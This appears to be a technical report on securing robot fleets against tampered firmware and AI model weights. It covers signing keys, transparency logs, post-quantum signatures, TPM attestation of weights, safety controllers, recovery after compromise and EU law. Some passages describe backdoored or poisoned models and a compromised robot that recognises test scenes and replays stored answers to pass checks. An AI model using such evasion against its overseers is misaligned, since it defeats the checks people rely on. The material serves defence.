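A public log can expose an attacker who has a genuine signature and uses it on only a few robots. A thief with the warehouse maker's key would probably send a malicious model to one customer, where it would attract less attention. If the robots accept a release only with proof that its manifest is in a public log, the thief has to publish the manifest's hash. The maker watches the log, sees an entry it didn't make, and knows somebody else is signing in its name. Only the hash has to be public, so the weights can stay secret.

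The proof is small because the log is a hash tree. In a log of a million entries, a robot needs only about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, to confirm that an entry is included. But a dishonest log operator could show the robot one version of the tree and the maker another. To prevent this, independent organisations called witnesses can sign the tree's current root after checking that the log has only added entries since the previous root. The robot then also requires signatures from several witnesses.

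A log can reveal a malicious release but doesn't block it. The maker could have robots wait 24 hours after a release appears in the log before installing it, which would give people time to object but also delay urgent fixes. A log also wouldn't have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because SolarWinds would have logged the malicious release as its own, and every customer would have found the entry they expected.

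### Who should be able to sign

These defences all assume that the maker should hold the keys. Many owners and some governments disagree.

Makers object to owner-held signing keys on safety grounds. A humanoid can fall on someone, and its maker tests particular combinations of model, controller and hardware. An owner who retrains the balance network could lengthen the robot's stopping distance without noticing, and an injured person would probably still blame the maker. An owner's key is also another key that attackers could steal. A maker can afford a hardware security module and staff on call, whereas a warehouse operator may keep its key on an office laptop.

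Owners reply that they are responsible for the people around the robot and may need to repair it when the maker can't or won't. Embodied, which made a children's robot called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so the robots were about to stop working. Luckily for owners, Embodied still had developers who could issue an update. They prepared a last one that let owners connect the robots to their own server, but owners had to install it before the company's servers shut down.

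Researchers also want to know what a maker has put in its software. In 2023 the Polish group Dragon Sector reported that Newag's trains contained code that disabled them after they had spent time at competitors' workshops. Newag denied responsibility and sued the researchers. A maker can meet part of this demand without giving up control, because inspecting software requires only permission to read it, not to install a changed version. Makers who encrypt their firmware and treat every inspection as an attack restrict access more than safety requires.

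Some governments and public bodies worry about the maker itself, especially a foreign one. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, drove an electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong into a disused mine, where outside signals couldn't interfere, and examined its connections. It found that Yutong could reach the bus remotely for software updates and diagnostics, and concluded that the maker could in theory stop it. Ruter did not report that Yutong had misused this access. The worry is still reasonable, because an inspection covers only the software installed at the time. The maker can later replace that software with a new version that carries a valid signature, and its government might be able to order it to do so. But blocking the maker's updates altogether would leave known flaws unrepaired.

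There are three main arrangements. In the second, the robot accepts a release signed by either side, and in the third it requires both signatures.

| | Maker's key only | Owner can add a key | Maker and owner both sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner install modified software? | No | Yes | Only if the maker signs it |
| Can the maker install something the owner refuses? | Yes | Yes, unless the owner can remove the maker's key | No |
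| Chance that a thief can sign, with an independent 1% risk for each key | 1% | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| If the maker closes | Updates end | The owner can continue | Updates end, unless the maker arranged a handover |

Requiring both signatures suits the warehouse fleet best. The operator can try each release on one robot before signing for the other 49, and nobody can change the fleet without the operator knowing. The 0.01% applies only to stolen keys, though. An operator would probably approve a release with a hidden backdoor, as SolarWinds' customers did, because the operator's tests would find nothing wrong. The second signature also adds little protection unless the operator closes the maker's other ways into the robots, such as support logins.

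The contract should cover what happens if the maker closes. The maker could sign in advance a handover package that lets an owner add a key, and leave it with a third party. Anyone who obtained that package could take over robots, so it should work only when someone presses a button inside the robot's casing. The same precaution makes sense wherever owners can add keys, since it stops an attacker from adding one over the network. For research robots, the maker could let the owner sign the VLA but still use its own key to sign the balance controller, which can limit speed and force.

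### When the signature algorithm weakens

An attacker who can calculate the private key doesn't need to steal it. RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most common kinds, are safe because nobody knows a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do it, and every robot contains the public key. Post-quantum algorithms rely on mathematical problems that researchers expect to remain hard even for quantum computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2022) announced CNSA 2.0, which lists the post-quantum algorithms approved for national security systems.

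On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant cryptography faster, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency asked operators to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, that their algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". The notice is aimed at military and intelligence systems, so a warehouse operator doesn't have to follow it, but the reasoning applies to any robot with a key in its fuses.

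The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". iTnews' *Tech vendor coalition sounds encryption alarm* reported that Reuters could not reconcile this with the NSA's own notice, which had called the threat significant. The two statements may be compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit this year could still matter a great deal for a chip that will be in service for 15 years.

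Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA's guidance tells operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software, but doesn't describe any algorithm as broken. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, but they did not name the affected algorithms. The Financial Times had reported that RSA was unaffected, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). thezvi's blog post *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* lists a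 3 December announcement by Google and Mozilla that they would move away from P-256, a popular elliptic curve. The announcement may hint at a flaw in P-256, but it isn't evidence of one. A robot maker whose updates depend on P-256 has good reason to plan that curve's replacement first.

### Choosing a replacement

The choice became less simple on 30 November, when Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The attack is faster than earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that a review group of outside cryptographers advised continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms and combining schemes built on different mathematics.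 But the result left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run, according to Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

Hash-based signatures depend only on a sound hash function, not on lattices. The robot already needs such a function to check its 6 GB of weights.

| Type | Example | Signature size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
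| Elliptic curve | P-256 | 64 bytes | A large quantum computer could forge it |
| Lattice | ML-DSA | 2.4–4.6 kB | Some new doubt about the mathematics |
| Hash-based, no record needed | SLH-DSA | 7.9–49.9 kB | Large and slow |
| Hash-based, with a record | LMS | A few kB | The signer must never use a one-time key twice |

According to Canada's Cyber Centre, SLH-DSA has very small public keys, but it is slower than ML-DSA and its signatures are larger. Even a 50 kB signature is negligible next to a 6 GB model, but it could be a problem for a boot ROM with little working memory.

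LMS gives the signer a fixed supply of one-time keys. A supply of 1,024 would cover monthly releases for 85 years, but would run out in less than three years if the maker also used it to sign a daily timestamp. The signer must record which keys it has used. If someone restores the signing computer from an old backup, it may use a key again, and two signatures from one key can let an attacker forge a third. LMS therefore suits firmware, which a maker signs rarely and under close control, provided the record stays inside the hardware security module.

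### Why a key in a chip is hard to replace

The key's hash in a robot's fuses and the signature-checking code in its boot ROM can't change after manufacture. Spare keys, like those on Jetson Thor, help if a signing key is stolen, but they don't help against a weak algorithm unless the ROM also supports a stronger one. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a trade article (gHale, 2026), quotes the security executive Keenan Skelly as saying "You replace it" about equipment whose cryptography was set at the factory.

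That advice is too pessimistic for robots in one respect, because the installer and the program that checks the model's manifest are ordinary software, and the maker can update them to require a post-quantum signature. A network attacker who could forge the boot signature still couldn't get a forged package installed. However, someone who already had root or physical access could write a forged bootloader to storage, and secure boot would let it start. The maker can therefore protect most robots from most attackers without changing the chip, but can't restore the protection against a lasting takeover until the owner replaces the board.

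The new installer should require both the old signature and the new one. If it accepted either, an attacker would only need to forge the weaker one. The maker has to send this update before attackers can forge the old signature, or the robots won't be able to tell the update from a fake.

Most warnings about quantum computers concern decryption rather than forgery. Someone can record a robot's encrypted video today and decrypt it in ten years. Changing the algorithm next year won't protect what they have already recorded, so any message that must stay secret for a decade needs strong encryption now. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only if the attacker can make it while some robot still trusts the old algorithm.

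That gives robot makers more time, but how much depends on how long their robots last. Suppose the warehouse operator buys robots in 2027 and keeps them for 12 years, and forgery becomes practical in 2035. For the last four years, a well-equipped attacker could defeat secure boot on any robot with an old algorithm in its boot ROM. Nobody knows when forgery will actually become practical, but a buyer can avoid the question by choosing a processor whose boot ROM already supports a post-quantum signature and checking with the maker that this option is switched on.

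## Checking, containing and restoring robots in service

The warehouse operator needs to know which model each of its 50 robots is running. It can't rely on the version number a robot reports, because an attacker who controls the robot's computer can make it report any number. Signing the report doesn't help if ordinary software on the robot holds the signing key. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the signature then shows only that the report came from a program with access to the key, and that program could be the attacker's.

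### How attestation works

Attestation uses protected hardware to store the signing key and the record of what the robot has loaded. This hardware is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which may be a separate chip or firmware in a protected part of the processor. A separate computer, the verifier, checks the robot's reply. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's description of the general design, distinguishes the verifier from the system that acts on its result. In the warehouse, that system could be the server that assigns jobs.

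1. Measure. During start-up, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM.
2. Record. The TPM combines each hash with the value already in one of its registers: new value = Hash(old value, measurement). Software can add measurements but can't set these registers to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears them. Malware that starts later therefore can't erase the record of what ran before it.
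3. Challenge. The verifier sends the robot a random number that it has never used before.
4. Reply. The TPM signs the register values together with that number. The robot sends back the signed reply and a log of the individual measurements.
5. Compare. The verifier checks the signature against the key it recorded for that robot on delivery. It then confirms the random number, recalculates the register values from the log and compares each hash with its approved list.

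Secure boot stops a robot from starting altered software, and attestation lets someone else find out which software it started. Both need a trustworthy boot ROM because they depend on the first code that runs.

Sokolov tested the exchange on a simulated TPM. When he recorded a different value for the model, the verifier reported a mismatch. When he sent an old, valid reply to a new challenge, the verifier rejected it because it contained the wrong random number. The recorded value was a stand-in rather than the hash of a real model file, so the experiment shows that the method works in principle but not how well a real robot would resist attack.

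### Including the weights

An ordinary attestation can succeed on a robot with the wrong model. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, is the usual tool for measuring files on Linux. Its documentation, *IMA and EVM Concepts*, explains that IMA hashes a file when a program first opens it, but only if a policy rule applies. A policy that covers only executable programs will not measure the model's weights.

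The verifier may also skip the weights even when IMA measures them. Keylime, an open-source verifier, repeatedly requests signed TPM reports and compares the file hashes with approved ones. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* explains how to exclude whole directories from the comparison. An administrator who gets 50 alarms after every monthly release could easily exclude the model folder to stop them.

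The maker should cover the model by adding an IMA rule for the files that hold its weights, scaling statistics and settings. The operator should approve each release's hashes before the robots install it. If the robot already uses fs-verity, IMA can record the fs-verity fingerprint instead of hashing all 6 GB again, according to the kernel's *ima policy* page.

Alternatively, the program that loads the model can hash the weights and add the result to a TPM register before running the model. The verifier must also check the loader, because an altered loader could record the approved hash and run something else. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a similar method for protected servers, which hash the weights once at start-up and sign the result together with the verifier's random number.

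If the VLA runs on a second computer, that computer must produce its own evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe devices in which one main computer collects evidence from the others and forwards it. If the model runs in the cloud, the provider's server must produce the evidence.

A fresh reply can still contain old measurements. The IETF draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation* (2026) explains that a new challenge requires a new signature but doesn't necessarily cause the device to measure anything again. If a robot loaded its model at 6 a.m. and answers a challenge at noon, its reply shows what it loaded at 6 a.m. IMA won't detect weights that an attacker has since changed in memory.

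Buyers should also check that the TPM is in use, which an assessor can do in minutes by reading its start-up registers. NVIDIA says that the firmware TPM on its Jetson Orin computers can prove the state of their hardware and software to outsiders. But in the NVIDIA forum thread *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration*, a developer reported that the TPM was present but these registers contained only zeros, and suspected that nothing was sending it measurements.

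### What attestation costs on small computers

The TPM exchange itself is quick. Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation*, added a TPM to a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot's start-up check took 314 milliseconds and covered its identity and hashes of its system state, but not an AI model.

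Hashing the weights takes much longer. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool that checks model files before loading them, took 3.3 seconds for a file of about 1 GB. At that speed, the warehouse model would take about 18 seconds. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a graphics processor can do this up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor, though a robot's smaller graphics processor may gain less.

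*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond measuring the model at start-up. It uses a protected area of a microcontroller to prove that a particular program and model produced a particular result. This added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to each run. The microcontroller is far too small for a VLA, but a similar method might suit a small network such as an obstacle detector.

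*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) hides a known pattern in each layer of a language model, and a protected program checks a few randomly chosen layers while the model runs. In tests on an eight-core Arm board, with models of 1 to 15 billion weights, this increased the time per word fragment by 8 to 9% on average, compared with 473 to 626% for running the whole model in protected memory.

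An attacker may escape detection for a while if each check covers only some of the model's layers. In one example, the system checks 4 of a model's 36 layers at a time. If an attacker has changed four layers, the chance that ten checks miss all of them is 0.7%. If only one layer has changed, the chance is (32/36)¹⁰, or about 31%. It falls below 1% after 40 checks. The larger problem for a robot is that *AttestLLM* assumes a trustworthy operating system, which an attacker with root access may control.

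For the warehouse fleet, the most practical choice is to hash the weights at each daily start and include the result in the attestation. When a robot fails the check, Birkholz and colleagues suggest restricting its access, taking it out of service or flagging it for repair. The operator should treat repeated failure to reply the same way, because an attacker could otherwise avoid detection by blocking the replies.

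### Replaying recorded scenes

A behavioural check can find faults that a file hash misses, such as a program that loads the right weights but doubles every movement. The maker records perhaps 200 scenes, each with camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions. It runs the approved release on them and stores the resulting movements. The operator later feeds the same scenes to a robot with its motors switched off and compares its output with the stored movements. This also works for cloud models, whose files the operator can't hash.

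The outputs may differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs or chips. Some VLAs also start each calculation from random numbers, so the test has to use numbers chosen in advance.

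The maker can set a tolerance by running the approved model on several robots known to be clean. If their hand positions never differ by more than 0.2 mm, a tolerance of 1 mm would allow for rounding and still catch a movement of 4 cm where the approved model gives 2 cm. A wider tolerance would let an attacker hide larger changes.

A compromised robot could recognise the test scenes and return the stored answers. The operator can make this harder by keeping a large set of scenes off the robots and choosing different ones for each test.

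### Watching for drift in the field

Operators can also watch for gradual or sudden changes in how robots perform, such as more dropped boxes or more frequent emergency stops. How quickly a change shows up depends on how many robots it affects.

Suppose robots normally fail 5% of their tasks. The fleet's 10,000 daily tasks then produce about 500 failures, with a standard deviation of about 22 from chance alone. If a new model raises the failure rate to 6%, the operator will see about 600 failures on the first day, far outside the normal range. If only one robot has the altered model, it will fail about 12 of its 200 daily tasks instead of 10, and the operator would need about three weeks of records before the extra failures reached three standard deviations.

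Worn grippers, new packaging and different lighting can cause the same changes, so an alarm is a reason to inspect a robot rather than proof of an attack. Releasing each update to a few robots first lets the operator compare them with robots still running the old model in the same conditions.

The evidence should come partly from outside the robot, for example from fixed cameras or the scanners that record each box. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) notes that ROS 2's security features protect messages between programs but don't verify that the data match the robot's physical state. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) proposes running the monitoring program in protected hardware, because ROS 2's security features wouldn't stop an attacker with privileged access.

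As with acceptance tests, neither check reveals a backdoor until its trigger appears. The robot may then hurt someone before a monitor raises an alarm.

### A safety layer the model can't override

The robot therefore needs limits that apply whatever commands its model outputs. A separate safety controller can enforce them if it has its own sensors and can stop the motors independently of the main computer. These parts should be safety-rated, meaning their designers have shown, to a stated level of reliability, that they will still bring the robot to a safe state when something fails.

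The emergency stop button should act directly on the safety circuit. If it only sends a message to the main computer, an attacker who controls that computer can ignore the message. On a wheeled robot, the circuit can cut motor power and apply the brakes. A walking robot may fall if its motors lose power, so it has to crouch or sit first, which requires a working balance controller. The maker should keep the software for this stop off the computer that runs the VLA, and the operator should keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

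The safety controller should also limit speed, force and the area in which the robot may move. It has to measure these itself. If it gets the robot's speed from the main computer, a compromised program can report 0.5 m/s while the robot moves at 2 m/s. A laser scanner that detects people should likewise connect directly to the safety controller.

Many robots also have safety filters, which are software that corrects unsafe commands, but *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these filters can fail to prevent collisions after deployment.

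### Stopping with and without a speed limit

Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres in front of a warehouse robot. The robot takes t = 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by a = 1 m/s every second, gently enough to keep its balance and hold its box. From speed v, its stopping distance is

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

The approved model normally moves the robot at 0.5 m/s near people, but a tampered model commands 2 m/s. The table compares a robot that follows this command with one whose safety controller enforces the lower speed.

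| | No enforced limit, 2 m/s | Enforced limit, 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking starts | 0.60 m | 0.15 m |
| Braking distance | 2.00 m | 0.125 m |
| Total | 2.60 m | 0.275 m |
| Person stands still 2 m away | The robot hits them at about 1.1 m/s | The robot stops about 1.7 m away |
| Person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | Collision | The robot stops with about 0.4 m to spare |

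Both robots detect the person at the same moment and brake equally hard, so the difference comes entirely from the speed limit. The limit also makes a collision less harmful, because a robot moving at a quarter of the speed has one-sixteenth of the kinetic energy.

The limit makes a 40-metre trip take 80 seconds instead of 20. The operator could allow 2 m/s in fenced aisles, provided the safety controller, rather than the model, determines whether the aisle is empty.

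### What the limits can't prevent

A robot can do harm without exceeding any of its safety controller's limits. It could slowly place a heavy box on the edge of a high shelf, leave a pallet in front of a fire exit or put a toxic product among food orders. The controller measures speed, force and position, so it can't detect this kind of harm. The operator needs other precautions, such as keeping dangerous goods where the robot can't reach them and having a person or a scanner check important deliveries.

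The limits also protect people only if an attacker can't change them. If the monthly model update can write to the safety controller, a malicious package could raise the speed limit from 0.5 to 2 m/s. The safety controller should therefore have its own signing key and installer, and should accept changes only while someone holds down a switch inside the robot's casing. These protections must cover its speed settings and maps of permitted areas as well as its program. Updates will be slower, but the safety controller should need far fewer of them than the model.

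### Restoring a compromised robot

A factory reset provides little assurance as a first response if the compromised software performs it. An attacker can make the robot show a progress bar, restart and report a clean version without replacing anything. Even a reset that works as designed may copy files from a recovery partition that the attacker has changed, or clear the user's settings without replacing the model's weights. It may also destroy evidence of how the attacker got in. The following order avoids these problems.

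1. Isolate the robot. Staff should bring it to a safe stop, then disconnect its network cable and turn off or block its Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile connections. They should leave the computer on if that is safe, because its memory may contain evidence that disappears when the power goes off. The operator should also block the robot's accounts on the fleet server and pause updates to the other 49.

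2. Preserve the evidence. A specialist should copy the memory if possible, then remove or connect to the storage and copy it with equipment that can't write to it. The specialist should record the hash of each copy. The operator should save the update package, server logs and attestation records too. Any legal deadline for reporting the incident may already be running.

3. Reinstall from trusted media. On a clean computer that has never been connected to the robot, a technician checks the signature on the maker's full software package. The public key should come from somewhere the attacker couldn't have changed, such as a printed copy supplied with the contract. The technician then writes the storage directly, without using the robot's own installer. This should replace every partition, including the spare model, and the software on any second computer or motor board. Passwords and keys stored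 on the robot need replacing as well.

4. Verify the boot chain. The technician confirms that the robot accepts only software signed with the maker's key and then runs a fresh attestation that includes the model. The recorded scenes provide a further check before anyone turns on the motors. If the robot can't prove what it started, the operator should consider replacing its main board.

5. Find out how the package arrived. The robot should stay off the network until the operator knows this, or the attacker may simply return by the same route. The signature on the malicious file is a good place to start.

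| What the investigators find | Likely explanation | What to fix first |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature on a malicious release | Someone misused the maker's key or changed the file before signing | The maker's build and signing systems |
| An invalid or missing signature, with a record of a normal installation | The installer didn't check properly | The installer, on every robot |
| A changed model with no record of an installation | Someone wrote to the storage directly | The flaw or account that gave access |
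| A genuine but outdated release | A rollback attack or a technician's mistake | The rollback counter and update records |

An attacker with root access can delete or forge the robot's installation log, so investigators should compare it with update server and network records.

6. Examine the rest of the fleet. The operator should begin with robots that received the same package, used the same USB stick or shared a network with the first one. Checking a sample isn't enough. If 5 of the 50 robots are compromised and the operator checks 10 at random, there is about a 31% chance of finding none of them. Robots with a trustworthy attestation that covers the model can be checked remotely in minutes. For the others, someone has to read the storage from outside, one robot at a time.

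Some malware prevents a device from restarting so that nobody can install a fix. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware timer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh proof that the device is healthy. On a walking robot, the timer should trigger a controlled stop through the safety controller before forcing a restart, because a sudden restart could make the robot fall on someone.

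## What laws and standards require

European Union law requires robot makers to protect updates from tampering, but none of the main texts requires a digital signature. Each specifies a result, such as protecting the integrity of data, and the maker must choose and justify a method. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Rule | Duty that bears on updates | Does it name a signature or start-up check? | Applies from |
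|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity rules | Protect networks and personal data | No | 1 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | No | 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Protect safety-critical software and data; keep records of changes | No | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Distribute updates securely; protect data and programs | No | 11 December 2027 |
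| AI Act, Article 15 | Make high-risk systems resilient to attack | No | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Protect the authenticity and integrity of updates | No | Road vehicles only, already in force |

### Secure updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including the warehouse robots if their maker sells them in the EU. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it also covers a model in the maker's cloud if the robot needs that model to perform one of its functions. The Act doesn't cover medical devices or products made only for defence.

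*Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) contains the two requirements that matter most for a model update. The first is to protect the integrity of stored and transmitted data, commands, programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user", and to report corruption. The second is to provide a secure way to distribute updates, so that flaws are fixed in good time.

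The maker has to write a cybersecurity risk assessment explaining how the robot meets each requirement or why a requirement doesn't apply. The assessment has to cover users' health and safety, so the maker could hardly ignore the neural network that controls the robot's arms. The robot also has to meet every requirement that applies to it.

Several other duties affect how a maker organises its releases:

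- It should send security fixes separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. The warehouse operator could then repair a faulty installer without also accepting that month's model.
- It has to handle flaws for at least five years, or for the robot's expected life if that is shorter. The period should also reflect how long people expect to use the product, which gives an operator who keeps robots for 12 years a good argument for longer support.
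- It has to keep each security update available for at least 10 years. The robot may still refuse an old one, so this doesn't conflict with rollback protection.

Makers can assess most products themselves. The Act sets stricter requirements for listed categories, such as some connected toys, but an ordinary warehouse robot isn't on the list. The CE mark on such a robot is the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules, and it may rest only on the maker's own assessment. A buyer should ask to see the part of the risk assessment that covers model updates.

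### Reporting an attack

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that a malicious actor has exploited and severe incidents affecting a product's security. They must report these to both a national computer emergency team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Suppose the maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that someone has used a flaw in its installer to replace the model on a customer's robot. The maker must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report on the flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If the event also counts as a severe incident, a final report on the incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. The maker must also tell the affected users.

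The definition of a severe incident includes incidents that could introduce "malicious code" and those that damage a product's ability to protect important data or functions. Choosing a robot's movements is surely an important function, so it wouldn't help a maker much to argue that a replaced set of weights contains no code.

These deadlines apply to the maker, even if it is outside the EU. The operator may have its own duties under other laws. Anyone may voluntarily report a flaw to a national team or ENISA, so researchers who distrust a maker have an alternative to publishing immediately.

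### Safety-critical software and data in machinery

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes many household appliances and machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. But a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application still counts as machinery, so a maker can't avoid the regulation by letting the buyer install the VLA.

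Section 1.1.9 of Annex III (on EUR-Lex) requires the maker to identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and to protect them adequately against accidental or deliberate corruption. The robot must show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to its software or configuration.

Section 1.2.1 adds that control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The robot must also keep its log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. A hash of every installed release would make that log much more useful, but the regulation doesn't require one.

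The section covers data as well as software, so the main question about model weights is whether they are critical to safety. A maker with a separate safety controller could argue that they aren't, but that argument is weaker if the model can still cause injury within the controller's limits.

Under the rules on "substantial modification", an operator who installs a different model may take on the maker's legal duties if the maker hadn't planned for the change and it creates a hazard that requires new guards. The maker's planned monthly updates aren't substantial modifications.

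### The AI Act after the July 2026 changes

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must also take measures against attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). A backdoored base model fits the description of model poisoning well.

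The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its most consequential change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

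For many robots, the more important change is that the omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the technical duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly, as Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. A warehouse robot that would have been high-risk only because it is a machine therefore no longer has to meet Article 15. VicOne's statement that the AI Act classifies many robot deployments as high-risk now needs qualifying.

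A robot's use can still make it high-risk, for example if its AI also monitors and evaluates workers. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on this classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A high-risk robot that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting that act's requirements, provided the maker's declaration shows the required level of protection.

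ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* notes that the omnibus also amended the Machinery Regulation, so makers should work from the amended text.

### Whether the law covers weights

VicOne writes that neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act specifies verification of model weights "as an explicit compliance requirement". This is correct, since neither mentions checking weights against a hash or signature. Later in the article, VicOne makes the stronger claim that current frameworks "do not mandate" such verification. Whether that is true depends on how one reads the laws' general wording.

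The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as "computer code". Read narrowly, this definition leaves model weights outside some of the Act's duties, because a file of 3 billion numbers isn't code in the ordinary sense. The Act also defines a component as software or hardware, so on this reading a maker could leave the vision-language-action (VLA) model out of its software bill of materials. Even the duty to protect integrity applies only "where applicable", based on the maker's risk assessment.

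On the broad reading, the duty to protect integrity covers the weights whether or not they are software, because it applies to stored data, "personal or other", as well as programs and configuration, and weights are plainly stored data. A maker would struggle to justify leaving them unprotected, since changing them changes how the robot moves. The duty to report corruption also means that the robot needs a way to detect it, and comparing the file's hash is the obvious one.

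The broad reading is more convincing for the integrity duty, while the narrow reading is stronger for the bill of materials. Even the broad reading doesn't require a signature. A maker could try to justify using an encrypted connection and strict access controls instead, although these are weak protection if the update server is compromised. The integrity duty doesn't apply until December 2027, so no authority has yet had to decide such a case under it.

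A maker that relies on the narrow reading also takes a legal risk. In a May note on industrial AI, Taylor Wessing (2026) advised makers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards exist, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Free model-signing tools exist, so a maker whose robot injured someone after a model swap would have to explain why it hadn't used them.

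### A more detailed model from road vehicles

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for cars, lorries, trailers and some agricultural vehicles. It doesn't apply to warehouse robots, but it is a good basis for a contract to buy them. Glama's copy, *UN Regulation No. 156*, defines software as "digital data and instruction", so a car maker can't easily argue that a neural network's weights aren't software.

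The maker has to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates well enough to reasonably prevent tampering and invalid updates. The regulation doesn't name signatures, but it's hard to see how a maker could prove authenticity across a whole fleet without them or something similar. Its other requirements resemble the update sequence for the warehouse robot:

- Before release, the maker checks that the update is compatible with each target vehicle's last known hardware and software.
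- It assesses whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle after the change. For a robot with a new model every month, this would often be the hardest requirement to meet.
- It keeps a register of approved software versions with data for checking their integrity, which may include hashes.
- For wireless updates, the vehicle has to return to its previous version or enter a safe state if installation fails. It must have enough power to do so before it starts.
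- The user has to be able to learn the purpose of the update beforehand and whether it succeeded afterwards.

UNECE R156 differs from the Cyber Resilience Act mainly in that an outside authority checks the maker's work. The authority assesses the maker's update process, issues a certificate lasting up to three years and tests a vehicle to confirm that the documented measures are in place. itemis' *UNECE R156* gives the starting dates as July 2022 for new vehicle types and July 2024 for all new vehicles. The closest standard is ISO 24089, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

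### Standards an assessor can use

A harmonised standard is one whose reference the European Commission has published as a way to meet a particular law. A product that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Other standards can still be useful evidence of compliance.

| Standard | What it asks about updates | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-4-2, industrial components | Check an update's authenticity and integrity before installing it | Authenticity check and start-up check, depending on the security level |
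| EN 18031, radio equipment | Install only software whose authenticity and integrity are valid | A signature is one of several accepted methods |
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Consider cyber threats that could affect safety | Mainly a risk assessment |

IEC 62443-4-2 is the most useful of these for testing a robot's computer. It has four security levels. At level 1, which covers accidental or casual misuse, an embedded device must check the integrity of the software it needs to start. From level 2, which assumes a deliberate attacker with simple means, it must also verify that this software and any updates are authentic. The start-up requirement may not cover a VLA, because the computer can start without one. A separate requirement covers the integrity of software, configuration and "other information", which is broad enough to include weights.

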